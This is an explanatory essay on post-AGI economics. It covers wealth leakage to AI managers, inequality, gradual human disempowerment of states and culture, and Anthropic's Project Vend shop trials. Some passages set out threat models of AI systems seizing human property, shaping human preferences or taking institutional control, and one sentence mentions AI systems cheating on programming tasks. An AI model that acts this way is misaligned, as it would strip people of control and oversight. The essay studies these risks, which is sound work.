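A hundred doublings would multiply total wealth by about 10^30, far more than one planet's resources could plausibly support. A leakage rate of 1% would therefore do almost no harm on any timescale that matters to people now alive. At a rate of 50%, with growth as fast as in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, people would lose half their share within a single parliamentary term.

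Beren and the advocates of yielding early could both accept this table, but they disagree about which row is realistic, and no one has measured the leakage rate of an AI economy. As a rough comparison, a fund manager who charges 1% of a client's assets each year when investments return 5% takes a fifth of the growth, a leakage rate of 0.2. If returns rose to 50% and the fee stayed the same, the rate would fall to 0.02. The leakage rate therefore depends partly on whether AI managers could claim a percentage of the profits or only a fee for their work, and competition between them would help owners most by limiting them to a fee.

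### Whether owners can steer what they own

Even with a leakage rate of zero, owners would not necessarily keep power if they could not direct their property. Advocates of yielding early reasonably distinguish power that an owner has delegated, and can take back, from power that now belongs to the AI system itself. A badly chosen goal does limited damage if the owner can notice the problem and move the money elsewhere. On this view, people keep their power as long as they can dismiss an AI manager, however rarely they do so.

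Beren doubts that people could keep power through ownership, because a company's nominal owners may keep all their legal rights even after the AI systems that run it make the real decisions. The point of no return would then come well before people lose their shares. Critch had described how this might happen, with boards that stop meeting because meetings slow their companies down.

Even if AI managers did everything owners asked, the owners could have little influence on the result, because AI systems might shape what they want. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), an essay on the assumptions economists make about advanced AI, compares people with a five-year-old child. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. AI systems that understood the world far better than people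 might change human wishes just as easily.

This comparison probably exaggerates the near-term danger. Unlike a small child, an adult can consult several competing advisers, although this gives less protection the more alike those advisers are.

The two sides recommend opposite policies. Advocates of yielding early want open development and as much competition as possible, both among AI systems and among the places where people can keep their wealth. Beren wants humanity to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, at least until people can merge with the technology. Beren would still allow AI agents that handle short, well-defined jobs.

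Neither side predicts poverty for people who own capital. Beren expects many people to live better than today's billionaires in some respects, even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and thinks human political power may outlast human economic power. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* went further and denied that a peaceful loss of influence would necessarily be bad. Whether one agrees depends largely on how much one values human control for its own sake. People who value it only as protection against mistreatment still have reason to worry, because they might need it later and would have no way to get it back.

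### Frozen and widening fortunes

The leakage model treats humanity as a single investor. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) is instead about how differences between people would change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for.

Laine begins with how hard it is to turn money into results. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and gave it more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has done far better. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care about things other than pay. AI workers would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power could run copies of the best one. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of companies without having to find human founders.

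People without money would then lose their main way of overtaking people who have it. If everyone's AI advisers were equally good, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and always stay in the same order. Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal version of Norway, where everyone lives well on a vast common resource but nobody's ambitions make much difference. Politics might not undo this. Laine cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes all large past reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or epidemics.

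Scott Alexander replied in January 2025 with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, which suggested eight ways the prediction might fail, several of them involving space colonies or virtual worlds. The one he thought fairly likely was government action. Voters who tolerate large fortunes today because they think the economy needs them might not tolerate immortal plutocrats who do no work. A tax that pushed the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would gradually make everyone equal.

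Alexander also doubted that the ranking of people by wealth would stay fixed. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the original fortune. Saving habits would also matter a great deal at high rates of return. In his deliberately extreme example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment.

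Alexander's example fits badly with the idea of a freeze, and Trammell and Patel explain why the gap between fortunes might keep growing. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Equipment needed workers to use it, and a worker gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers' wages rose. Robots that can do every job would remove this check on inequality, because they stay useful however many there are.

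Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If income came only from capital, and everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also kept saving more and getting into better investments, the coefficient would keep rising. Most wealth would eventually belong to people who had started rich, spent almost nothing, and taken enough risk to grow their fortunes quickly without going bankrupt.

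The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* (2026) that this description fits an AI system better than it fits any person. Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts that might accumulate money for centuries but leave out AI systems that hold property and have instructions to maximise their returns. If the law or weak oversight allowed such systems to exist, they would accumulate wealth faster than even the thriftiest family. A permanent human aristocracy of wealth therefore requires a leakage rate very close to zero.

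### Whether anyone would honour old property claims

Each of these forecasts assumes that recorded ownership will still be honoured. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often just a row in a database belonging to a state or a company. It means something because the state has a monopoly on violence, can detect violations and is willing to act on them. Economic models usually take this enforcement for granted, which is reasonable when studying a new kind of engine but much less so when studying AI systems that might help to run the police and the courts.

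*On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the idea that shares in AI companies could one day buy moons and galaxies. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. Similarly, an AI system much stronger than any state could ignore human claims, or trick people into signing them away. Many such systems might agree to respect each other's property but leave people out of the agreement. The essay adds that even a kind AI system would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

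In the comments, Alexander defended an outcome between extinction and universal benevolence. Companies train their AI systems to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users well and obey the law. Anyone who wanted to secretly change the specification to serve one chief executive would have to get past the company's safety staff, its shareholders and the government. If this sort of alignment held as the systems grew more capable, the new order would develop out of the old one. Money could keep its value, partly because the people in charge would be rich and partly because nobody would have time to organise a revolution.

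Other readers objected that AI systems at the time did not reliably follow their specifications, since they sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Another pointed out that in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had recommended, real power passes to a small oversight committee and the shareholders no longer matter much. Alexander replied that the committee would need support from business leaders and officials, who would have their own reasons to keep money in use. This is a decent argument that money would survive, but a weaker one that shareholders would be secure, because their property would then depend on what the committee allowed.

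Some writers think that people would be safer if AI systems had property too. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that current law puts people and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would let the two sides make many small trades, so each would have something to lose from a fight.

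Trade of this kind works best while AI systems still want something that people produce. Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize went further in an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), arguing that AI systems would respect the property even of people who did no useful work. His example was Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and share it out, but then every state would wonder whether it was next. People who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest. After the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

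Filan answered that Alaskans are productive and resemble other Americans, whereas people in this future would be neither productive nor similar to the AI systems. Filan argued that the systems could agree to take property only from those who contribute nothing. Assadi replied that any AI system should expect newer models to make it obsolete eventually, so a rule against robbing the obsolete would protect its savings as well as people's. Filan suspected that old AI systems could stay useful through upgrades. Assadi said that if so, people might be able to upgrade themselves too.

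Assadi's argument works if AI systems cannot find a clear line between people and themselves. That condition may not hold. *Dos Capital* notes that societies have often taken property from powerless groups while protecting everyone else's, and "not human" would be an easy line to draw. The argument is stronger against a sudden, complete seizure, which would alarm investors of every kind, than against a special tax or a slow change in the rules.

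AI property rights would also raise the leakage rate, because AI systems would keep their wages and profits. *Dos Capital* concludes that AI systems would end up with all the capital even if they respected every human claim. A discussion of Salib and Goldstein's proposal, also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, gives one reason to doubt this. When machines made manufacturing more productive in the twentieth century, its share of the economy fell because its products became so cheap. If AI made other products cheap in the same way, services that only people could provide might take a growing part of all spending. A reader responded that no such services would remain in the long term. Property rights for AI systems may therefore reduce the risk of robbery but make the human share shrink faster, which is worthwhile only if robbery was fairly likely to begin with.

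### People who own nothing

According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42% held no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house is useful to live in but doesn't help make robots or chips, and most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Even in a very rich country, a large part of the population therefore cannot keep power through ownership.

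Keeping power through ownership is barely an option for most other people. A commenter on Laine's essay put total world wealth at $500 trillion, so a person with $1 million owns two billionths of it. No investor with that little could direct an economy by buying shares. Small owners would need to act together through pension funds, associations or governments, and they would then depend on whoever ran them.

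Demand for human service might keep some wages up, as in Hanson's variation. In a later Forethought essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell calls such services "human-intrinsic" because customers are partly paying for a person's involvement, as at a concert. People without capital could earn a living this way, but their income would depend on the tastes of the rich.

*Malthusian Competition* is more optimistic. It argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in whatever work they are least bad at relative to AI, that voluntary trade makes both parties better off, and that most of the world already lives with wealth and power in other people's hands. But comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that wages will cover food and rent. In Hanson's model, wages fell below subsistence even though every exchange was voluntary. The post's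 better suggestion is to treat the future as a commons that belongs to all of humanity and have AI systems pay for whatever part of it they use up. That would give an income to people who own nothing else.

Without some such arrangement, people with neither capital nor saleable skills would live on private charity or public support. *Dos Capital* argues that their only alternative would be death, but that such a productive economy could support everyone with a very small tax. The tax would still require a government able to collect it.

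Trammell and Patel show why this could be hard. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If she puts all her new investment in the other country and returns are 5% a year, she will have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade. If returns are 100% a year, it takes one year. Poor countries would have a harder time still. They have been catching up with rich ones because imported machines make their workers more productive, and that would stop when machines no longer needed workers. Natural resources would not make up for it soon, since they bring in only about 5% of world income.

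Trammell and Patel conclude that an effective tax on capital would need strong international cooperation. Advocates of yielding early instead want many competing jurisdictions, with capital free to move between them, so that no government can take too much from human owners. That freedom would also let owners, human or AI, avoid paying to support people who have no capital.

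## The 2025 argument that states and culture would follow the economy

A government able to tax AI-run firms for everyone's benefit would still need a reason to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that this reason might disappear. According to the paper, governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI took over these roles, the same institutions could carry on without serving people.

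### Six claims

The paper's argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being necessary.
3. A system that needs less human work and thought becomes harder for people to influence in either way.
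4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and might eventually be unable to stay alive.

The argument rests mainly on the idea that being necessary protects people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and her own wages pay for it. None of them has to care about her. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook this protection because nobody has ever lived without it.

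None of the six claims requires an AI system to disobey anyone. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, defended the argument even for a world where developers have solved alignment.

The paper describes a relative and an absolute form of disempowerment for each system.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
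| Economy | People live well on dividends or benefits but direct a shrinking share of spending and investment | AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and materials, so necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in a small corner, as Indigenous art does in North America today | People cannot understand the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Elections continue and crime falls, but officials mostly approve what AI recommends | The state treats people as a nuisance and governs by laws that no person can follow |

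### Firms that hand over decisions

American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People are therefore behind most of both demand and supply. The paper describes several pressures that could change this. Firms that insist on strict human oversight will decide more slowly than their rivals, as in Critch's production web. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI.

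The last pressure could begin before AI is good enough to do the work. If students and employers expect machines to take over a profession, they will invest less in training for it. That will leave fewer skilled people, which makes automation more attractive. Wages might not fall early enough for people to notice the threat, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

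In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that they will therefore lose their income to AI. If AI systems receive no pay, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they are paid, he expects competition to keep their pay low, as advocates of yielding early did, and governments could tax whatever was left after running costs. Competition also doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because a person can stay competitive by telling her AI to earn as much as possible for her and never checking on it.

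Kulveit replied that, as Beren had argued, it is hard to buy a share of everything during a technological revolution, and that both property and redistribution depend on the state. Davidson asked why this was new, since property already depends completely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

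That is a good answer about risk, but Davidson is right that the end of wages does not by itself transfer anything to AI. This is easy to miss in a model. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), for example, defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that people receive. By that definition, human power falls to zero when machines do all the work, even if people own every machine and spend all the proceeds.

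### States that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to weaken the hold that taxpayers, soldiers and officials have over governments. A country that relied on human soldiers and administrators could fall behind one that used AI. Rulers would also like AI officials, which would not take bribes or build their own factions if successfully controlled. But an automated police officer, unlike a human one, would refuse to fire on a crowd only if somebody had designed it to.

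The paper's main parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, draws the same parallel and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. They better illustrate relative disempowerment, because their citizens receive extensive public services but have little say in how they are governed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

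Historical evidence on how people won the vote gives the dependence argument some support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why ruling elites shared power and found three reasons, each of which automation could weaken.

European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers who needed many willing soldiers, and higher taxes to pay for them, offered political rights in return.

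Industrial economies needed educated workers, which made public schooling attractive to the rich. This explanation is weaker, because the benefits took decades to arrive and no single factory owner received much of them.

**Growing equality.** As the gap between rich and poor narrowed, the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution.

Von Knebel found much less evidence that rulers gave way because they feared armed citizens. Democracy is not noticeably more common where many people own guns, and Libyans, who had about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air force to bring down Gaddafi. Yet his review also cites work arguing that Britain, France, Sweden and Germany reformed to avoid unrest. Both findings could be true, since strikes and riots can frighten a government even when few people own guns.

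The review is more informative about how people gained the vote than about whether they would lose it. Pensioners do not serve in the army and most no longer earn wages, yet politicians compete hard for their support. This suggests that established democratic institutions depend less on each voter's usefulness than Kulveit and colleagues claim. But pensioners live in societies that still need most adults, so their case does not show what would happen if the state needed hardly anyone. Waiting to find out would be risky, because a study that von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they start to become autocratic.

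### Why a stronger ruler might spare people

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, formally models how far human usefulness would protect people. The AI in the model is far more capable than any person, cares nothing for human welfare, and wants zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. It gains more by stealing than by trading if nobody responds, but less if people can punish the theft severely enough.

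Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If people cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, the AI takes less so that they stay. If they cannot leave either, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because ruining them would leave less to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays them in advance. The worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares only about the short term.

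These results are encouraging only while people produce something the AI wants. Suppose people on a piece of land make goods worth 100 a year and the AI takes 30. If machines on the same land could make goods worth 200, a patient AI would gain more by removing the people. In Thompson's model, an AI's patience protects people because their future output is valuable to it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to eliminate that value. The model therefore makes the dependence argument more precise but doesn't refute it.

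### Whether anyone would still be in charge

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence over the state but asks how its leaders would lose it too. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they will have honest AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control, and the group is small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI.

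Kulveit answered with the example of the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, and early kings could set the rates and spend the money. The tax authority still belongs to His Majesty in name, but the king now has almost no say in how it is run. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the government as an institution, so that its nominal leaders gradually come to do little more than sign documents. If the AI served a president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which both citizens and officials would resist.

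Another participant objected that English kings lost power through violence and the fear of it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, his son James II lost the throne in a revolution, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to Louis XVI of France. On this reading, the monarchy's decline is closer to an AI takeover in which a few violent defeats persuade everyone else to surrender. This is a serious problem for Kulveit's example, though the later stages of the decline were gradual and mostly peaceful.

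One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders could also lose control by trading it away. A ruler might accept a bargain in which AI makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then inherits everything. If several rulers accepted, others might have to do the same to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

Some readers wanted a concrete story in which AI, rather than a dictator or group of shareholders, ends up in control. They asked, for example, why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more machines. The paper has no such story, which leaves its claim about total disempowerment much weaker than its claim about ordinary citizens. Ordinary citizens would begin to lose power in the same way whether or not a human elite kept control, but the remedies differ. A constitutional limit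 on presidents would help against a human elite but do little about institutions that nobody directs.

### Culture made by and for machines

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Many spread because they are useful, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past, a belief that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. AI systems could remove that limit, because they could write, recommend and repeat ideas without human followers.

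People would have good reasons to bring AI into their culture. An AI companion can be endlessly patient, and an AI writer can produce a story for one reader at almost no cost. Once enough conversation and entertainment depended on AI, avoiding it would cut a person off from others. Some ideas might then spread mainly because machines reproduce them easily.

The paper gives a small example from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In early 2023 the chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data that developers used to train later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and developers have usually been able to suppress the behaviour.

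*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that before people compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assistants subtly change the values expressed in their users' work, and those users still outperform people working without AI, culture could drift even though every piece of work has a human author.

Davidson thinks that audiences could prevent much of this. If people have most of the money, they will decide what sells. Those who let addictive media damage their lives will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are flourishing. Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what audiences want. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which have influenced Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson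 replied that people would still have some control over culture because they would own the AI systems that produce it.

A participant in the same discussion offered a more hopeful comparison. The French court read Voltaire, even though he attacked its privileges, because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI could give every cause plenty of good writers. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of AI-generated content, that 1% might be as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose it. This would help only if readers could find it and had not already lost interest.

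### How a loss in one system could spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, states and culture runs in both directions, which weakens the objection that these systems will correct each other. A government can regulate a harmful industry, but the industry can also use its profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI-run firms could do the same.

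Solving one problem can also create another. If the state supported everyone with taxes on AI, people would keep their incomes but lose the bargaining power that taxpayers have over governments. The state would also gain power over them, because it could stop the payments. If it protected people from manipulative media, it would gain more control over what they read. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that even very able readers accept the economic argument and then avoid its implications for the state and culture, often by returning to details of the economics.

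Davidson suggests that the government could reduce this dependence by taxing AI once to give everyone some capital, then requiring people by law to invest it and spend only the returns. No legislature would have to approve new payments each year, but the state would still have to protect small investors' property.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values that guide how they vote and regulate. It says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only source it cites for this is from 2014, which is weak support for such a large claim.

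A simple calculation shows what the dispute about feedback depends on. Suppose that people lose one point of economic influence, and that this costs them *p* points of political influence. Suppose also that each point of political influence they lose costs them another *q* points of economic influence. The total economic loss is then

1 + pq + (pq)² + … = 1 / (1 − pq)

as long as *pq* is between −1 and 1. The table gives both links the same strength. In the bottom two rows, *p* is negative because people respond to the economic loss by organising and gaining political influence.

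| Political effect of the economic loss | Strength of each link | Total economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| People lose influence | 0.5 | 1.3 points |
| People lose influence | 0.9 | 5.3 points |
| People lose influence | 1 or more | No limit |
| People organise and gain influence | 0.5 | 0.8 points |
| People organise and gain influence | 0.9 | 0.6 points |

Moderate reinforcement makes the loss only a third larger, so Kulveit and colleagues need strong links to reach a catastrophe. Nobody has measured them.

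In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that the paper gets the direction of some links wrong, includes only feedback that makes things worse, and treats people as onlookers. Textile workers in England broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which should make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour and welfare laws absorbing shocks that would cause more conflict elsewhere.

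This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but resistance might not succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. People whose jobs or investments depended on AI would defend it, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers.

Davidson thinks gradual change would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how governments might waste that time by repeatedly dealing with visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, and never addressing the slow loss of human participation behind them. In this scenario, elections continue, but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

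### Loyal advisers and the skill to use them

Much of the optimistic case depends on AI advisers loyal to individual people. They could explain a bill before a vote, help millions of small shareholders act together, and warn a president about a bad bargain. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates, so the dispute is about whether they would be enough.

Davidson argues that partly aligned AI would soon become better aligned. Companies could use millions of AI researchers to improve alignment, and each improvement would make the next one easier. He also tried to make the best case against his own view. In that scenario, people prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side, so companies stop selling honest ones and persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. A few people insist on the truth, but everyone else takes their warnings as insults. Davidson found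 this case more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it.

One of the paper's authors pointed out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another expected honest, well-aligned AI to perform so much worse than other AI that competition would stop people from using it. This is an empirical claim, and if true, it would seriously weaken the optimists' case.

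People also need some skill of their own to judge advice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how that skill might disappear. Human capability grows with practice and fades as people delegate more, while delegation increases whenever the AI is more capable than they are. Let *K* be the AI's capability on a scale where a fully skilled person scores 1, and let *γ* measure how readily people switch. If people start with full skill and delegate almost nothing, the small amount they do delegate changes at the rate

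γ(K − 1)

Delegation spreads when *K* is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. If *γ* is 1 per year, early delegation doubles about every seven years with an AI that is 10% better than a skilled person, and every 17 months with one that is 50% better.

The model also explains why people might not recover. Learning depends on both the skill they have left and the share of the work they still do, so it almost stops when either is close to zero. In a related model from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people can end up in either of two lasting states depending on where they begin, and AI help can improve their performance in the short term but reduce it in the long term.

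Both models leave out institutions that could make people practise. Airlines, for example, train pilots in simulators for emergencies they rarely face. A parliament could keep staff who work without AI, though it would have to pay for work that a machine could do faster.

### What labour's share of income measures

Labour's share of income is not a simple test of the dependence argument because it can be measured in several ways. One measure is the share of gross domestic income that goes to employee pay and benefits, which in the US might hypothetically be 49.6% in a particular quarter.

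The 60% in Kulveit and colleagues' paper comes from the Penn World Table, an international set of economic data, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn by their own work. The 49.6% would cover only employees, so it would leave out the earnings of a plumber who owns her business, for example. The difference between the two figures would therefore not mean that labour's share had fallen by ten percentage points. If the self-employed received 8% of national income and two-thirds of this was a reward for their work, including that portion would raise the 49.6% to about 55%.

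The two figures also have different denominators, gross domestic income and GDP. Gross domestic income adds up what everyone earns from production, and GDP adds up spending on what the economy produces. The totals should be equal but differ slightly because statisticians use different data for each. The 60% is a rough long-run average, while the other figure is for a single quarter. The paper says labour's share has been stable for over a century, but the Penn World Table goes back only to 1950.

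Several things other than AI can lower the share of income that goes to employees:

- Profits may rise because firms face less competition, or because the economy is recovering from a recession.
- Weaker unions or cheaper foreign suppliers may hold down pay.
- Tariffs and sales taxes count as part of gross domestic income, so raising them reduces everyone else's share.
- Equipment that wears out quickly adds to gross income, because the total includes the cost of replacing it.

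The last of these matters during a boom in data centres. Suppose national income is 100 and employees receive 50. If firms then earn an extra 2 that only covers the wear on new servers, employees' share falls to about 49%, even though nobody's pay has changed and no owner is better off.

A low labour share may mean that the economy relies less on employees than it used to, which is relevant to the dependence argument. It does not show that people as a whole have lost income or control, since most of the remaining income goes to human owners and governments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

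## Trials of AI-run businesses in 2025 and 2026

Critch's production web and Kulveit and colleagues' dependence argument both rely on the assumption that AI-directed organisations will be more efficient than human ones. Without that advantage, customers and investors would have little reason to prefer them, and a board would lose nothing by continuing to make its own decisions. Until 2025, support for this assumption was almost entirely theoretical. Since then, several companies have given AI systems real money to run small businesses, and most of these businesses have lost money.

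### The case for fully automated firms

In January 2025 Dwarkesh Patel published an essay about what a company would be like if AI systems did all the work, including the management. Tyler Cowen quoted its opening in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution. Patel thinks that even people who believe human-level AI is close underestimate its effects, because they picture everyone with a very clever assistant. He expects the larger advantages to be collective, since a company can copy and merge software, which it cannot do with its staff.

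Copying would change hiring first. A firm with one outstanding engineer cannot employ a thousand more like her, but it could run a thousand copies of an outstanding AI system. It could also copy good managers and whole teams that already worked well together. Copying would also speed up selection among organisations, because a successful firm could copy itself exactly instead of hoping that a new branch would pick up the old one's habits.

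AI workers could also share what they learn. A company loses most of what a saleswoman knows about her customers when she leaves. If a thousand AI salespeople each dealt with 500 customers a year and added what they learned to a common model, they would together gain as much experience in one year as one person could in a thousand years. Much of that experience would be repetitive, but they would quickly become familiar with rare problems.

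Patel's most original point is that an AI chief executive could know a large company in more detail than a human can. A human chief executive relies mainly on summaries, which pass through several layers of managers who may have reasons to leave things out. Patel imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, that runs many copies of itself. The copies could follow the details of every department and combine what they found, so decisions at the top would take account of far more information. The copies that carried out those decisions would already know the reasons for them. If this worked, an AI-run firm might avoid the inefficiency that usually comes with size.

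### Reasons to doubt the advantage

Copies of an AI system share its mistakes as well as its skills. Suppose a chain has 100 branches, and each manager has a 1% chance of ruining a branch in any year. If the managers are people who make independent decisions, the chain loses about one branch a year, and loses more than five only about once in 2,000 years. If they are copies that all respond identically to the same conditions, the chain usually loses nothing but has a 1% chance each year of losing all 100 branches. The average loss is the same, but the second chain has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. It could protect itself by using AI systems from several developers, but it would lose some of the easy coordination that Patel describes.

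A manager also needs local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier is about to go bankrupt. An AI system could ask the staff, but only if it realised it needed to.

Someone has to be liable for an unpaid debt or an injured customer, so an owner may want a person to check important decisions, which gives up some of the speed gained by using AI. Some customers will also pay more to deal with people, which probably matters a great deal in childcare but very little in wholesale steel.

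Finally, each copy needs computing power, which costs money. Patel's argument is strongest for a large company that can spread the cost of a good decision over billions of dollars in sales. In a small shop, the software might cost more than the manager it replaced.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known trial. Anthropic, an AI company, let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging software. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

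The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the AI replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers, and brought discounts back within days of announcing their end. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free. The AI kept that price after a customer pointed this out, so a lack of local knowledge was only part of the problem.

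Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures. It also pointed out that businesses could adopt an imperfect AI manager if it matched human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business, and it expanded to New York and London. The AI could now see what it had paid for each item and search suppliers' websites properly. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required the AI to look up actual prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices and waiting times increased, but the quotes became realistic.

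Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive. The two agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. The trial is a small but direct example of how little a copy adds as a supervisor when it makes the same mistakes as the worker.

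People still had to intervene occasionally. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price the following January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

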